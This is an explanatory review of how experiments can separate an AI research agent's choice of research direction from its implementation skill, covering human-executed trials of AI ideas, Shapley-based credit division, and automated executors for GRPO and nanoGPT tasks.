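# Separating the choice of research direction from implementation skill in AI research agents

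## The two skills behind a research result, and how an experiment can separate them

An AI research agent is a large language model that reads the literature, writes code, runs experiments and reports the results largely by itself. A software framework, often called a scaffold or harness, gives the model tools and memory. Developers use these agents to improve machine-learning systems, analyse data and draft papers, and many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that agents will soon do much of AI research. Research requires two skills. *Direction choice* is deciding which idea, method or experiment to pursue next, and what to conclude from its result. *Implementation* is turning a chosen idea into working code, running it and reporting the result correctly. Most tests of research agents are *end-to-end evaluations*, in which one agent does both jobs and the evaluators score only the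 final result.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, which had lopsided results. The test used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without access to the paper, and a researcher from each original team then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model for tables has drifted from what the model expects. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and GPU time for experiments.

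The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers, while the human team did little more than patch a bug in the framework, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable prose. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They did not object to the initial ideas, which resembled their own early approaches, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. In the persona run, the agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after 5. In the other run, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then, with about 110 hours left, began arguing that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

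Kirgis and colleagues conclude that current agents can do the engineering of AI research but struggle with other critical parts of it. The reviewers' complaints were mostly about the choice of data and experiments, which is consistent with this conclusion. But the sample is only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A larger sample would still not separate the two skills, because in each run one agent made every choice and also carried it out.

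### What a final score hides

A research agent works in a cycle. Suppose a team asks one to lower the error of a small language model without using more computing time. The agent might propose dropping the worst web pages from the training data. It writes a filter to remove them and trains the model on the remaining pages. It then interprets the result by judging whether a 1% drop in error is more than the difference between two identical runs, and chooses what to try next. Proposing, interpreting and choosing again are part of direction choice, and the model or person who does them is the *planner*. Writing the filter and running the training are part of implementation, which is the job of the *executor*.

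Now suppose the error does not fall. The idea may have been poor because the bad pages did no harm. Or the implementation may have failed, because a bug in the filter threw out good pages or the training run stopped early. The team sees the same result in each case. A false negative from a broken test will also lead a planner to drop a good idea, so a choice that looks like bad judgment may be a sensible response to bad evidence. Skilled implementation can hide a weak idea too, since a mediocre idea that is tuned well can beat a better one built carelessly.

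An outside reader can't tell from the two rejected papers which skill failed. The agents gave up plausible hypotheses because of underpowered experiments. The planner may have been wrong to trust such small tests, or the executor may have been partly at fault for building tests that could not have shown the effect. Two of the five failure modes that Kirgis and colleagues found in the logs, poor awareness of the budget and a gradual neglect of instructions, are not specific to either skill. The coauthors disagree about whether the root cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or a tendency to lock on to an early belief. They repeated one of the two questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different framework and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes a quirk of the first framework a less likely explanation. But the rerun changed the model and framework together, and one system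 again did both the planning and the execution. To locate the fault, somebody would have to give the agents' plans to a competent human team, or the human team's plans to the agents.

Some systems divide the research cycle between two agents. In *PrimeScientist* (2026), a planner writes each candidate direction as a document containing a research question and an implementation strategy. The system then either sends an untested plan to a separate executor or revises a tested plan based on its result. This division does not show how much each agent contributed to the final result. Both agents share one budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so a poor result could come from weak plans, weak execution, or giving one agent too many tokens and leaving the other too few.

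*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes *research taste* as deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments are worth running, and what to conclude from the results. It cites Yilin Huang's 2026 position paper, *Why AI R&D Benchmarks Need to Measure Research Judgment Separately*, in this description, and distinguishes taste from implementation. It classifies end-to-end benchmarks as forward-looking, because the agent commits to its choices before anyone knows the outcome, but these benchmarks don't measure the two skills separately. Most tests of judgment alone are backward-looking. They ask a model to rank finished papers, or they check whether its ideas resemble papers that later had a high impact. The model may already have read how those papers fared, which weakens these tests.

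Mahajan and colleagues (2025) noted in *TastyBench* that there were many benchmarks for engineering skills and few for the rest of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) still lists generating and selecting ideas among the tasks that need evaluations. This gap matters in practice because a laboratory whose agents choose badly can have a human choose the direction and keep the agents as coders, but that arrangement helps little if the agents code badly.

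### Three designs

An experiment can separate the two skills by changing one at a time. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe an "identification problem" in agent testing. When two models get different scores, the difference may lie in the models or in the prompts, memory and tools around them. They want evaluators to hold those surroundings fixed. Their proposal compares whole models, each of which still both plans and executes, so it doesn't separate direction choice from implementation. An experimenter can apply the same kind of control inside the agent in three ways.

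One design has the same executor carry out plans from several sources, so that differences in the score reflect the plans. *DCAS* (2026) applies this design to software repair. A model receives the description of a fault and fixes it with no plan, with a plan of at most eight steps that it wrote itself, or with a plan from a stronger model. The repairing model, the benchmark and the scaffold stay the same. Comparing the model's own plan with the stronger model's plan isolates the effect of the plan well. The no-plan condition is slightly less controlled, because the model there works in one turn instead of two. The larger limitation for research is that the plan arrives once, before any code has run, so the design tests the opening proposal but not the interpretation of results or the next choice. TasteVal covers these steps with a loop in which models and human experts direct the same coding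 agent through repeated rounds of experiments.

**Fixed plan, varying executors.** The experimenter gives several executors the same written plan and can record the *completion rate* (the share of plans for which an executor delivers a working result), the *faithfulness* of the work (how closely it matches the plan) and the score of whatever works. The plan's level of detail matters a great deal. "Filter out the bad pages" leaves the executor to decide what counts as bad, which is part of choosing the direction. A plan that names the quality measure and the cut-off leaves much less to decide, and will probably make executors look more alike.

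In a **crossed design**, every planner works with every executor. This takes more runs than the other two designs, since three planners and three executors make nine combinations, and each needs repeated runs. But only a crossed design can show whether the benefit of a better planner depends on who carries out the plan, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

### Dividing the credit

Let *S(p,e)* be the average score when planner *p* works with executor *e*. A crossed design allows an experimenter to write it as a sum of four terms:

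$$S(p,e) = \mu + \alpha_p + \beta_e + \gamma_{pe}$$

The first term is the mean score over all planner-executor combinations. The second, the planner effect, is how far a planner's average score lies above or below that mean, and the third is the same difference for an executor. The last term, the interaction, is the part of a pair's score that the first three terms don't account for.

| | Strong executor | Weak executor | Average |
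|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planner | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| Weak planner | 40 | 35 | 37.5 |
| Average | 60 | 42.5 | 51.25 |

The strong planner's effect is 65 − 51.25 = 13.75, and the strong executor's is 60 − 51.25 = 8.75. Adding both effects to the mean of 51.25 gives a predicted score of 73.75 for the strong pair. The actual score is 80, so the interaction for that pair is 6.25.

The interaction determines what a partial experiment would find, even though it looks small in that form. Replacing the weak planner with the strong one adds 40 points with the strong executor and 15 with the weak one. Replacing the weak executor with the strong one adds 30 points on the strong planner's plans and 5 on the weak planner's. Suppose one laboratory compares planners using the strong executor, and compares executors on the weak planner's plans. It measures 40 points for planning and 5 for execution, and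 concludes that research is nearly all direction choice. A second laboratory compares planners using the weak executor, and executors on the strong planner's plans. It measures 15 points for planning and 30 for execution, and concludes that execution matters more, though both laboratories measured correctly.

One way to choose a single division is the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing what a group produces together. It averages each part's contribution over the possible orders of upgrading the weak pair, which scores 35. If the planner is upgraded first, the score rises 15 points to 50, and upgrading the executor then adds 30. If the executor is upgraded first, the score rises 5 points to 40, and upgrading the planner then adds 40. Planning is therefore credited with (15 + 40) / 2 = 27.5 points and execution with (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5. The main attraction of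 the rule is that these credits add up to 45, the full gap between the weak pair and the strong pair.

The better planner alone adds 15 points and the better executor alone adds 5. The remaining 25 points appear only when both are in place. The Shapley value splits these equally, giving the planner 27.5 points in total and the executor 17.5. The equal split is a fairness convention, and nothing in the data shows that half of the joint gain came from the plan. A report that gives only the two Shapley values omits the most informative number in the table, the 25-point joint gain.

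The method extends to more than two parts. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, divided agents into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They ran each module either on a small default model or on the model under test, and scored all sixteen combinations. For a set *N* of modules, where *v(C)* is the success rate when the test model runs the modules in *C*, the credit to module *i* is

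$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|N|-|C|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

With two modules both weights equal one half, and the formula reduces to the average above.

Credits computed in this way can be negative. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) switched five components of an agent on and off in all 32 combinations, using a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On a test of multi-step question answering, tools raised accuracy by an average of 17.7 percentage points, while planning lowered it by 2.9. This shows that a planning step can make a weak model less accurate. But planning here was an extra step in answering questions, which is very different from choosing a research direction, so the result is more relevant to the method of computing credits than to research.

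Noise affects the estimate of the interaction most. If repeated runs of the same pair vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single run in each cell measures the 25-point joint gain with a standard error of 20, because the gain is calculated from four noisy scores. Reducing the standard error to 5 takes sixteen runs per cell, or 64 in all.

Even with perfect measurement, the split of credit between planning and execution depends on which agents are compared. If the weak executor were replaced by one that scores 35 with either plan, while the planners and the strong executor stayed the same, the total gap would still be 45. But the better plan would no longer help the weak executor, so the Shapley credits would become 20 for planning and 25 for execution, and planning's share would fall from 61% to 44%. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, found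 such an executor, a locally deployable open-weight model that scored no higher with a much stronger agent's designs than without them.

A "share due to planning" therefore holds only for a stated set of executors, planners and tasks. Zhu and colleagues point out that people who test graphics processors follow a similar rule. They run every chip on the same reference machine and do not compare scores from different reference machines. Jaffe and Sherburn likewise define their measure of taste relative to one fixed coding agent, and they expect it to shift if that agent is replaced.

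## Human researchers carry out ideas written by people and by an AI

A fair comparison of planners needs an executor who can carry out any of their plans. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), at Stanford University, considered coding agents too unreliable for this and hired people instead. Their paper, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, reports a randomized trial in which 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one idea, without knowing whether it came from a human expert or a language model. The ideas, and a first round of scores for them, came from the team's earlier study.

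### The ideas and their first scores

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one project proposal each about *prompting*, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions but not the model itself. Such a project needs little hardware, and one person can finish it in a few months. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, including coding, safety and factual accuracy, and spent an average of 5.5 hours on the proposal.

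The AI ideas came from an agent built on a June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. For each topic, the agent collected up to 120 papers and generated 4,000 short ideas, and about 200 remained after near-duplicates were removed. The model then compared proposals in pairs over five rounds, and those with the most wins went to the reviewers. In a second AI condition, the first author picked the best proposals by hand. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide their source. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the human and AI proposals apart were right half the time, no better than guessing.

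Then 79 experts wrote 298 blind reviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, average novelty was 4.84 for the human ideas, 5.64 for the AI's top-ranked ideas and 5.81 for the hand-picked AI ideas. The AI's lead in novelty also held when the team averaged the scores by idea or by reviewer. The AI's top-ranked ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility than the human ideas (6.34 against 6.61), but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

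These scores are weak evidence for two reasons. First, reviewers barely agreed. The team used half of each idea's reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed with that sorting 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers of full papers at NeurIPS in 2021 reached 66% on a similar measure. Second, the human proposals were fairly ordinary. Most writers (37 of 49) came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas, while the AI's ideas had been selected from thousands through a contest.

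### How the trial worked

Si and colleagues registered their design and hypotheses before the trial, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. They recruited executors through social media, direct contact and conferences, and screened them with interviews. The executors had published about 15 papers on average.

Each executor named the topics they wanted to work on, and the team randomly assigned them a human or an AI idea from those topics. This let people work in areas they knew but kept them from picking the better-looking ideas. Nineteen people completed a human idea and 24 completed an AI idea. Each executor had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. The team paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, covered computing costs, and let the executors keep the project as their own.

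The executors could change experimental details such as the dataset or the baselines (the existing methods a new one is compared with), but not the core method. They had to list every change they wanted, and the team checked the lists. The team stopped and excluded one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the method.

A new group of 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews of the finished papers and code, with four or five reviews per project. They rated novelty, excitement, soundness, effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10, and code quality from 1 to 5. At the end of the form, reviewers saw an outline of the original idea and rated how faithfully the paper had followed it.

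### Whether the execution was equal

The trial had 43 executors instead of one, so its comparison of ideas is fair only if those who carried out the human ideas and those who carried out the AI ideas did equally good work. The control scores suggest they did. Average faithfulness was 6.48 for the human ideas and 6.42 for the AI ideas, and average code quality was 3.58 for both.

The code score measures whether the code is complete and well documented, so a well-documented bug would not lower it. The faithfulness scores are close, but they vary a lot between reviews, so the data are consistent with a true difference of about half a point in either direction.

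The soundness score is a bigger problem for the claim of equal execution. One question on the review form asks both whether the experiments are well designed and "Overall, is this project well-executed?" Human ideas scored 5.38 on this question and AI ideas 4.73. Si and colleagues treat soundness as an outcome of the idea, which is reasonable if the AI proposed weaker experiments. But the same gap would appear if the people with AI ideas had done worse work. Executors could also change the datasets and baselines, so the score doesn't separate the planner's effect on the experimental design from the executor's.

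The executors also repaired the plans, making about three kinds of change per project in both groups. They changed datasets in 18 of the 24 AI projects and 11 of the 19 human projects, and metrics in 13 AI projects and 5 human projects. One AI proposal called for a dataset that does not exist. Human proposals more often left out the exact wording of prompts, which executors had to fill in for 13 human ideas and 7 AI ideas. The AI ideas therefore received more human help with choosing data and metrics, which is part of choosing a research direction. An executor who followed every instruction literally would probably have got worse results from the AI ideas.

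### Two analyses of the final scores

The table gives the average scores before and after execution, with each idea counted once.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

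Si and colleagues first compared the final scores by treating each review as a separate data point. Human ideas scored higher overall than AI ideas, 4.00 against 3.41, with a *p*-value of 0.01. (A *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.) They also scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and soundness, but not on novelty. When the team averaged each project's reviews and compared the 43 projects, the gap in overall score was almost the same size, but its *p*-value rose to 0.175 and no difference was significant.

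The analysis by project is more trustworthy because the team randomized ideas, not reviews, and the four or five people who reviewed each paper reacted to the same flaws. The 181 reviews therefore contain much less information than 181 independent measurements. A smaller difference is that the first analysis tested only whether AI ideas were worse, while the second tested for a gap in either direction, which roughly doubles the *p*-value. Si and colleagues accept that they can't confirm their registered hypothesis that the two kinds of idea would differ after execution.

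The trial was too small to settle this question. If project scores vary about as much as the proposal scores did in the earlier study (a standard deviation of around 1.2), a trial of this size can reliably detect only gaps of about one point or more. The observed gap was 0.56. Detecting a gap of that size four times out of five would take about 70 projects in each group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

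The absolute scores were also low. On the review form, an overall score of 4 means "Ok but not good enough" and 3 means a clear rejection. Most of these projects would not have been accepted at a major conference, whether the idea came from a person or an AI.

### The drop from proposal to paper

Ideas vary a lot in quality, which makes it hard to compare averages across small groups. Si and colleagues therefore measured how much each idea's score changed between the proposal and the finished project. The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and by 0.63 for human ideas. The difference of 1.35 points is significant (*p* = 0.004), and AI ideas also fell significantly further on novelty, excitement and effectiveness.

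The trial's main result is that AI ideas dropped 1.35 points relative to human ones, from 0.79 points ahead as proposals to 0.56 points behind as finished projects. The 0.79-point lead shows only that reviewers liked the AI proposals more. On novelty, this initial lead accounts for 0.87 of the 1.04-point drop. The drop is therefore good evidence that reviewers overrated AI proposals relative to human ones. But it adds no evidence that the human ideas were better beyond the 0.56-point gap between finished projects, which could be due to chance.

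Part of the drop may be regression to the mean. Scores of proposals are noisy, so a group of ideas that happens to start high will tend to score lower the second time, even if the ideas are no worse than the rest. The 24 AI ideas in the trial started with an average expected effectiveness of 6.00. In the earlier study, all 49 of the agent's top-ranked ideas had averaged 5.48 and the 49 hand-picked ones 5.57. The 19 human ideas started slightly low, at 4.83 against an average of 5.10 for all 49. If both groups had returned to these averages, the AI ideas would have lost 0.4 to 0.5 points and the human ideas would have gained about 0.3. Together, these changes equal about two-fifths of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' drops in effectiveness. The same calculation for the overall score explains between 12% and 48% of the difference, depending on which AI average is right. Regression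 to the mean is therefore a substantial part of the result, but probably not all of it.

Of the 66 executors the team took on, 23 (35%) did not complete their projects. Si and colleagues attribute all but one of these cases to personal reasons, and they don't report how many of the 23 had AI ideas. A weak idea can make it easier to find a personal reason to stop. If this happened more often in one group, the remaining ideas would make that group look better than it was. Excluding the project whose idea was too vague to carry out causes a similar problem, because such an idea is a serious failure by the planner and removing it raises the average of whichever group it came from.

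Executors spent an average of 112.6 hours on human ideas and 93.7 hours on AI ideas. The extra 20% may have produced better papers, but it may also be a result of the ideas, since people work longer on a project that is going well. Executors with AI ideas rated themselves as more familiar with their topic (3.4 against 2.9 out of 5) and had a median of 11 papers, against 5 for executors with human ideas. Imbalances like these are normal with so few people, and it is not clear which group they helped.

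Each project had its own task and baselines, so there was no common measure of performance. The effectiveness score is a reviewer's opinion of the results in a short paper, and it also depends on how well the executor analysed the data and wrote the paper. The overall score for human ideas fell by 0.63 even though their novelty, excitement and effectiveness scores hardly changed, so reviewers were probably stricter with papers than with proposals. The novelty scores of AI ideas fell by about a point, which is harder to explain because the core methods stayed the same. Reviewers may have understood the methods better once they saw them working, or disappointing results may have made the ideas seem less original.

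### Why the scores fell

Si and colleagues first checked whether changes made by the executors had caused the drop in the AI ideas' scores. Six of the AI proposals had promised evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, and the executors replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. This hurt at least one project badly. Reviewers of the proposal "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" had been excited about the native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that without human evaluation it was hard to tell whether the outputs had improved. No human idea lost an evaluation this way. But when the team removed all six projects from the analysis, the overall score of AI ideas still dropped by 2.01 points.

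The team then sorted the reviewers' comments by subject. Reviewers of proposals wrote mostly about novelty and importance, and often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a proposal on reducing bias would deserve acceptance anywhere if its experiments succeeded, but that the paper might not even exist if they failed. Reviewers of finished projects almost always discussed the results. They also noticed missing baselines, unusual metrics and high computing costs, which reviewers of proposals had mostly overlooked.

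This convincingly explains why scores fall after execution, but it doesn't fully explain why the scores of AI ideas fell further, because reviewers saw the results of human projects too. The most likely explanation is that the AI proposals sounded more promising than they were. In the earlier study, a proposal's overall score correlated strongly with its excitement score (0.85) and hardly at all with its feasibility score (0.10). The agent had also selected its best ideas by comparing their text. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a similar weakness in a blind study of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version that the researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite, and a judge who read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten of them.

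Proposal scores also did not predict paper scores within each group. The correlation between the two overall scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For AI ideas, the correlation on excitement was −0.32, but with 24 ideas even that could be chance. Noise in both sets of scores is part of the reason, since it weakens any correlation. Still, the result casts doubt on tests of research taste that ask experts to rate ideas nobody has tried.

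Like the software-repair study *DCAS* but unlike TasteVal, the trial tested only the initial proposal, because the planner never saw any results. All the ideas were about prompting, where experiments are cheap and fairly easy to run. Si and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to projects that need complex modelling or large-scale training.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with ideas from 2025 or 2026 models, likely in part because of cost. Each project took about 100 hours, and each executor was paid roughly $2,700, so a trial with 70 projects in each group would cost more than $370,000 before computing and reviews. Coding agents would be cheaper, but the automated executor that the researchers tried during the earlier study often skipped or altered steps.

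*IdeaTaste* (2026) had reviewers rate proposals from LLM agents alongside 2026 research papers, without telling them which was which. Four of the six models it tested came out in 2026. The AI proposals scored lower on most dimensions, in one case by 26 points out of 100. In the earlier study the AI proposals scored higher, but the human ideas were much stronger this time. They came from finished papers and had already held up in their authors' experiments, while the earlier study used ideas that people wrote in a few hours. The blinding was also weaker, as reviewers labelled the AI proposals as AI-generated 46 to 49 percentage points more often than the papers. Nobody carried out the proposals, so, as with any rating of untested ideas, the scores don't show how well the ideas would work.

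*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated economics papers with human ones and scores ideas and execution separately. The gap was 2.23 standard deviations for idea quality and 0.90 for execution, so it concludes that ideas are the main weakness of AI research in economics. Si and colleagues' result points in the same direction. But the AI papers combine AI ideas with AI execution, and a judge who reads a poorly executed paper may mark down its idea as well. The trial avoids that problem by giving both kinds of idea to people to carry out.

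*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of AI safety research, comes closer to the trial's design, but AI agents carried out the ideas. It collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers and gave some agent runs one of these ideas to start from. Those agents had to implement the idea faithfully before they could drop it for a better one. The human researchers had no chance to revise their ideas, and agents without a human idea read the same literature, so the study does not present this as a test of whether human ideas help.

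### People running experiments that an AI chose

In biology, people usually have to carry out the experiments, because somebody has to handle the cells and chemicals. *Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) describes a system of agents that reads the literature, proposes experiments and interprets the results. To treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, the system proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away waste. It picked ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use that nobody had proposed for this disease. A human ran the laboratory work (*Model Discovery Agent*, 2026). Robin's data-analysis agent then analysed the raw data eight times, combined the answers and suggested follow-up experiments. This covers more of the choice of direction than the Stanford trial did, because the planner saw results and chose the next step. Ripasudil increased the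 clearing of waste in cells, but the abstract of *Robin* mentions no comparison with drugs chosen by people, and a single success can't show whether an expert would have chosen as well.

AI co-scientist is a system of agents that Google built on its Gemini models. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked it how to treat liver scarring by changing how cells switch genes on and off. The system suggested three kinds of protein to block. For comparison, one of the authors read the literature and chose two others. The team then tested drugs against all five on tiny clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells, while drugs against the scientist's two targets did not work.

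The same laboratory ran the same test on both sets of targets, so the design is sound, but five targets are far too few. If two of the five work and it makes no difference who chose them, both will be the AI's choices 30% of the time. One person's choices are also a weak baseline. The team tried only one drug against each of the scientist's targets, so a failure may reflect a poor drug rather than a wrong target. Of the AI's two successful targets, one was tested with one drug and the other with three, and all four drugs worked.

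In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the same system on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The system ranked existing drugs as possible treatments, and oncologists picked five from its top 30. Three of the five slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One, binimetinib, had already shown limited success in a clinical trial in advanced leukaemia. In a second round, the system could only propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts chose three of its proposals, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. In the most sensitive line of leukaemia cells, it took effect at about one-eighteenth of the dose that non-leukaemia cells needed.

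The paper reports no comparison group of drugs that oncologists picked without the AI, and none of drugs picked at random. Many cancer drugs and other toxic compounds slow the growth of cells in a dish, so three successes out of five mean little without a baseline. The oncologists' selection also makes it impossible to tell how much of the success came from the AI's list and how much from their judgment.

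Gottweis and colleagues also compared the system with biomedical experts, who wrote their best guess for each of 15 research problems. The system's ideas ended up with higher ratings than the experts' guesses, but those ratings came from a tournament in which the system's own agents compared the written hypotheses. Nobody tested the competing ideas in a laboratory.

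## The same ideas implemented by different models

In the Stanford trial, one person carried out each idea, so the trial can't show whether someone else would have got a different result from the same idea. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the same ideas to more than one language model. Their team includes the three researchers who ran the trial, who had earlier considered coding agents too unreliable to implement the ideas.

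### An automated executor

The team built a system that takes an idea in plain language and returns a score. A program called the Implementer sends a language model the idea and the code of a working baseline, and requests ten *patches* in parallel. A patch is a file listing the lines of code to add, remove or change. If a patch doesn't fit the baseline code, the model gets the error message and revises the patch, at most twice. The Implementer keeps the first patch that fits. The Scheduler then finds free GPUs for the changed code, and the Worker runs the experiment and uploads the results.

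A patch "fits" if a program can apply it to the existing files. The Implementer doesn't run the code or check that it does what the idea describes. If the experiment crashes, the Worker stops and the idea gets no score. Human programmers and most coding agents would read the crash message and fix the bug, so this executor leaves some ideas unscored because of bugs they would have fixed.

One of the two tasks Si and colleagues chose is to improve *GRPO*, a method for *post-training*, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group average. The planner proposes changes to the method, and the executor uses the changed method to train a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters for a fixed time. The score is the model's accuracy on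 a set of mathematics problems, and the baseline scores 48.0%.

The other task is *pre-training*, in which a new model learns to predict the next piece of text. The task uses a version of nanoGPT, a small open-source program for training language models, and gives each idea 25 minutes on eight GPUs. The score is the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The baseline scores 3.255.

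The planner can propose anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture. It also writes a short description of the code changes, sometimes detailed enough to include formulas and the names of the functions to edit.

### Sonnet 4.5's ideas in GPT-5's hands

Si and colleagues collected 50 ideas per task from each planner. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all released in 2025, first implemented their own ideas. GPT-5 then implemented ideas from other planners, including two open-weight models. The clearest comparison uses Sonnet 4.5's ideas, which both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 implemented.

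| Completion rate of Sonnet 4.5's ideas | Sonnet 4.5 implements | GPT-5 implements |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84% | 42% |
| nanoGPT | 90% | 78% |

On GRPO, Sonnet 4.5 got a valid result from 42 of its 50 ideas and GPT-5 from 21, a difference much too large to be due to chance. On nanoGPT, the counts were 45 and 39, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The GRPO gap may exist because GPT-5 is a weaker executor in this system, or because Sonnet 4.5 is unusually good at implementing its own ideas. Telling these apart would require Sonnet 4.5 to implement GPT-5's ideas, which the study didn't test. GPT-5 also completed clearly fewer of its own ideas than either Claude model completed of its own. This makes a general weakness at implementation more likely, though GPT-5's ideas may also have been harder to implement.

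The executor also affects which ideas get a score. Si and colleagues found that most crashes came from ideas that needed complicated changes or unsupported software packages. In one case, Opus 4.5 proposed limiting how far each training step can change the model, with a tighter limit for the early words of an answer. The executor completed this idea, and accuracy rose to 59.8%. Opus 4.5 also proposed a more elaborate version, in which the limit depended on how much the rewards differed between answers to the same question. That version crashed, so it is unknown whether the elaboration would have helped.

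### Averages over completed ideas

Si and colleagues report each planner's average score over the ideas that completed. This is a natural choice, because a crashed run has no accuracy, but it can bias a ranking of planners. Let *q* be the score that an idea would get from a competent executor, and let *c* equal 1 if the actual executor completes it and 0 if not. If the completed ideas get the score they deserve, their average is

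$$E[q \mid c=1] = E[q] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,c)}{P(c=1)}$$

The last term is the bias, which is zero if the executor fails equally often on good and bad ideas. If better ideas are more complicated and therefore fail more often, the covariance is negative and the planner looks worse than it is. Dividing the covariance by the completion rate makes the bias larger when few ideas complete.

Suppose an ambitious planner writes 25 simple ideas that would each reach 50% accuracy and 25 complicated ideas that would each reach 60%. A cautious planner writes 50 simple ideas that would each reach 53%. The executor completes 80% of simple ideas and 20% of complicated ones.

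| | Ambitious planner | Cautious planner |
|---|---|---|
| Average if every idea worked | 55% | 53% |
| Completion rate | 50% | 80% |
| Average over completed ideas | 52% | 53% |
| Average with failures counted as zero | 26% | 42.4% |

The ambitious planner has better ideas, but the executor completes so few of the complicated ones that the cautious planner scores higher. Counting failures as zero makes the cautious planner's lead much larger. The resulting number is useful to a laboratory that has only this executor, because it measures what the planner and executor will deliver together, but it also penalizes the planner for the executor's crashes.

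One remedy is to give the failed ideas to a model that is better at implementation. Sonnet 4.5 completed at least 21 of its own GRPO ideas that GPT-5 did not, so anyone with the run records could check whether those ideas were better or worse than the ones GPT-5 completed.

Even when runs finish, it can also be hard to tell bad ideas from bad implementation. Si and colleagues later had each model improve its ideas over ten rounds of search, and they sorted the ideas into those that changed existing settings and those that needed new code. GPT-5's nanoGPT ideas that changed only settings had an average loss of 3.254, almost the same as the baseline. Those that needed new code averaged 3.894, which is much worse, but they included GPT-5's best result, 3.170. Ranking by average score would therefore favour a planner that only adjusts settings, while ranking by best score would favour one that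 tries new methods. The poor average may come from bad ideas or from code that ran but contained mistakes, since the system checks only that a run finishes, not that the code implements the idea correctly.

### Training a planner on its executor's results

Si and colleagues also trained a planner, the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, on the executor's scores. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. The reward was accuracy for a GRPO idea, 1 divided by the loss for a nanoGPT idea, and zero for an idea that failed.

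The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 on GRPO and from 0.194 to 0.246 on nanoGPT, but the best reward in each round fluctuated with no clear trend. On nanoGPT, the planner converged on two simple changes: replacing one standard method of rescaling the network's internal signals with another, and averaging the model's weights over several recent points in training. These made up 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round and 119 of 128 at the end. The planner's reasoning before each proposal also became much shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning crashed more often.

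The size of the rewards helps to explain this. A nanoGPT idea that only matches the baseline earns 1/3.255, or 0.307. The best idea that any model found in the ten-round search had a loss of 3.141 and would earn 0.318. Matching the baseline therefore earns about 27 times as much reward as the further improvement to the best idea adds. If every completed idea had just matched the baseline, a rise in the completion rate from 63% to 80% would account for the whole increase in average reward. Si and colleagues describe the increase as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but these figures are the reciprocals of average rewards that include zeros for crashed runs, so they partly measure how often runs crashed.

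The planner adapted to its executor by favoring simple ideas, which is sensible when complicated ones usually crash. But it would probably keep favoring them if it later worked with an executor that could handle more. Its measured skill with one executor would then be a poor guide to its value with another.

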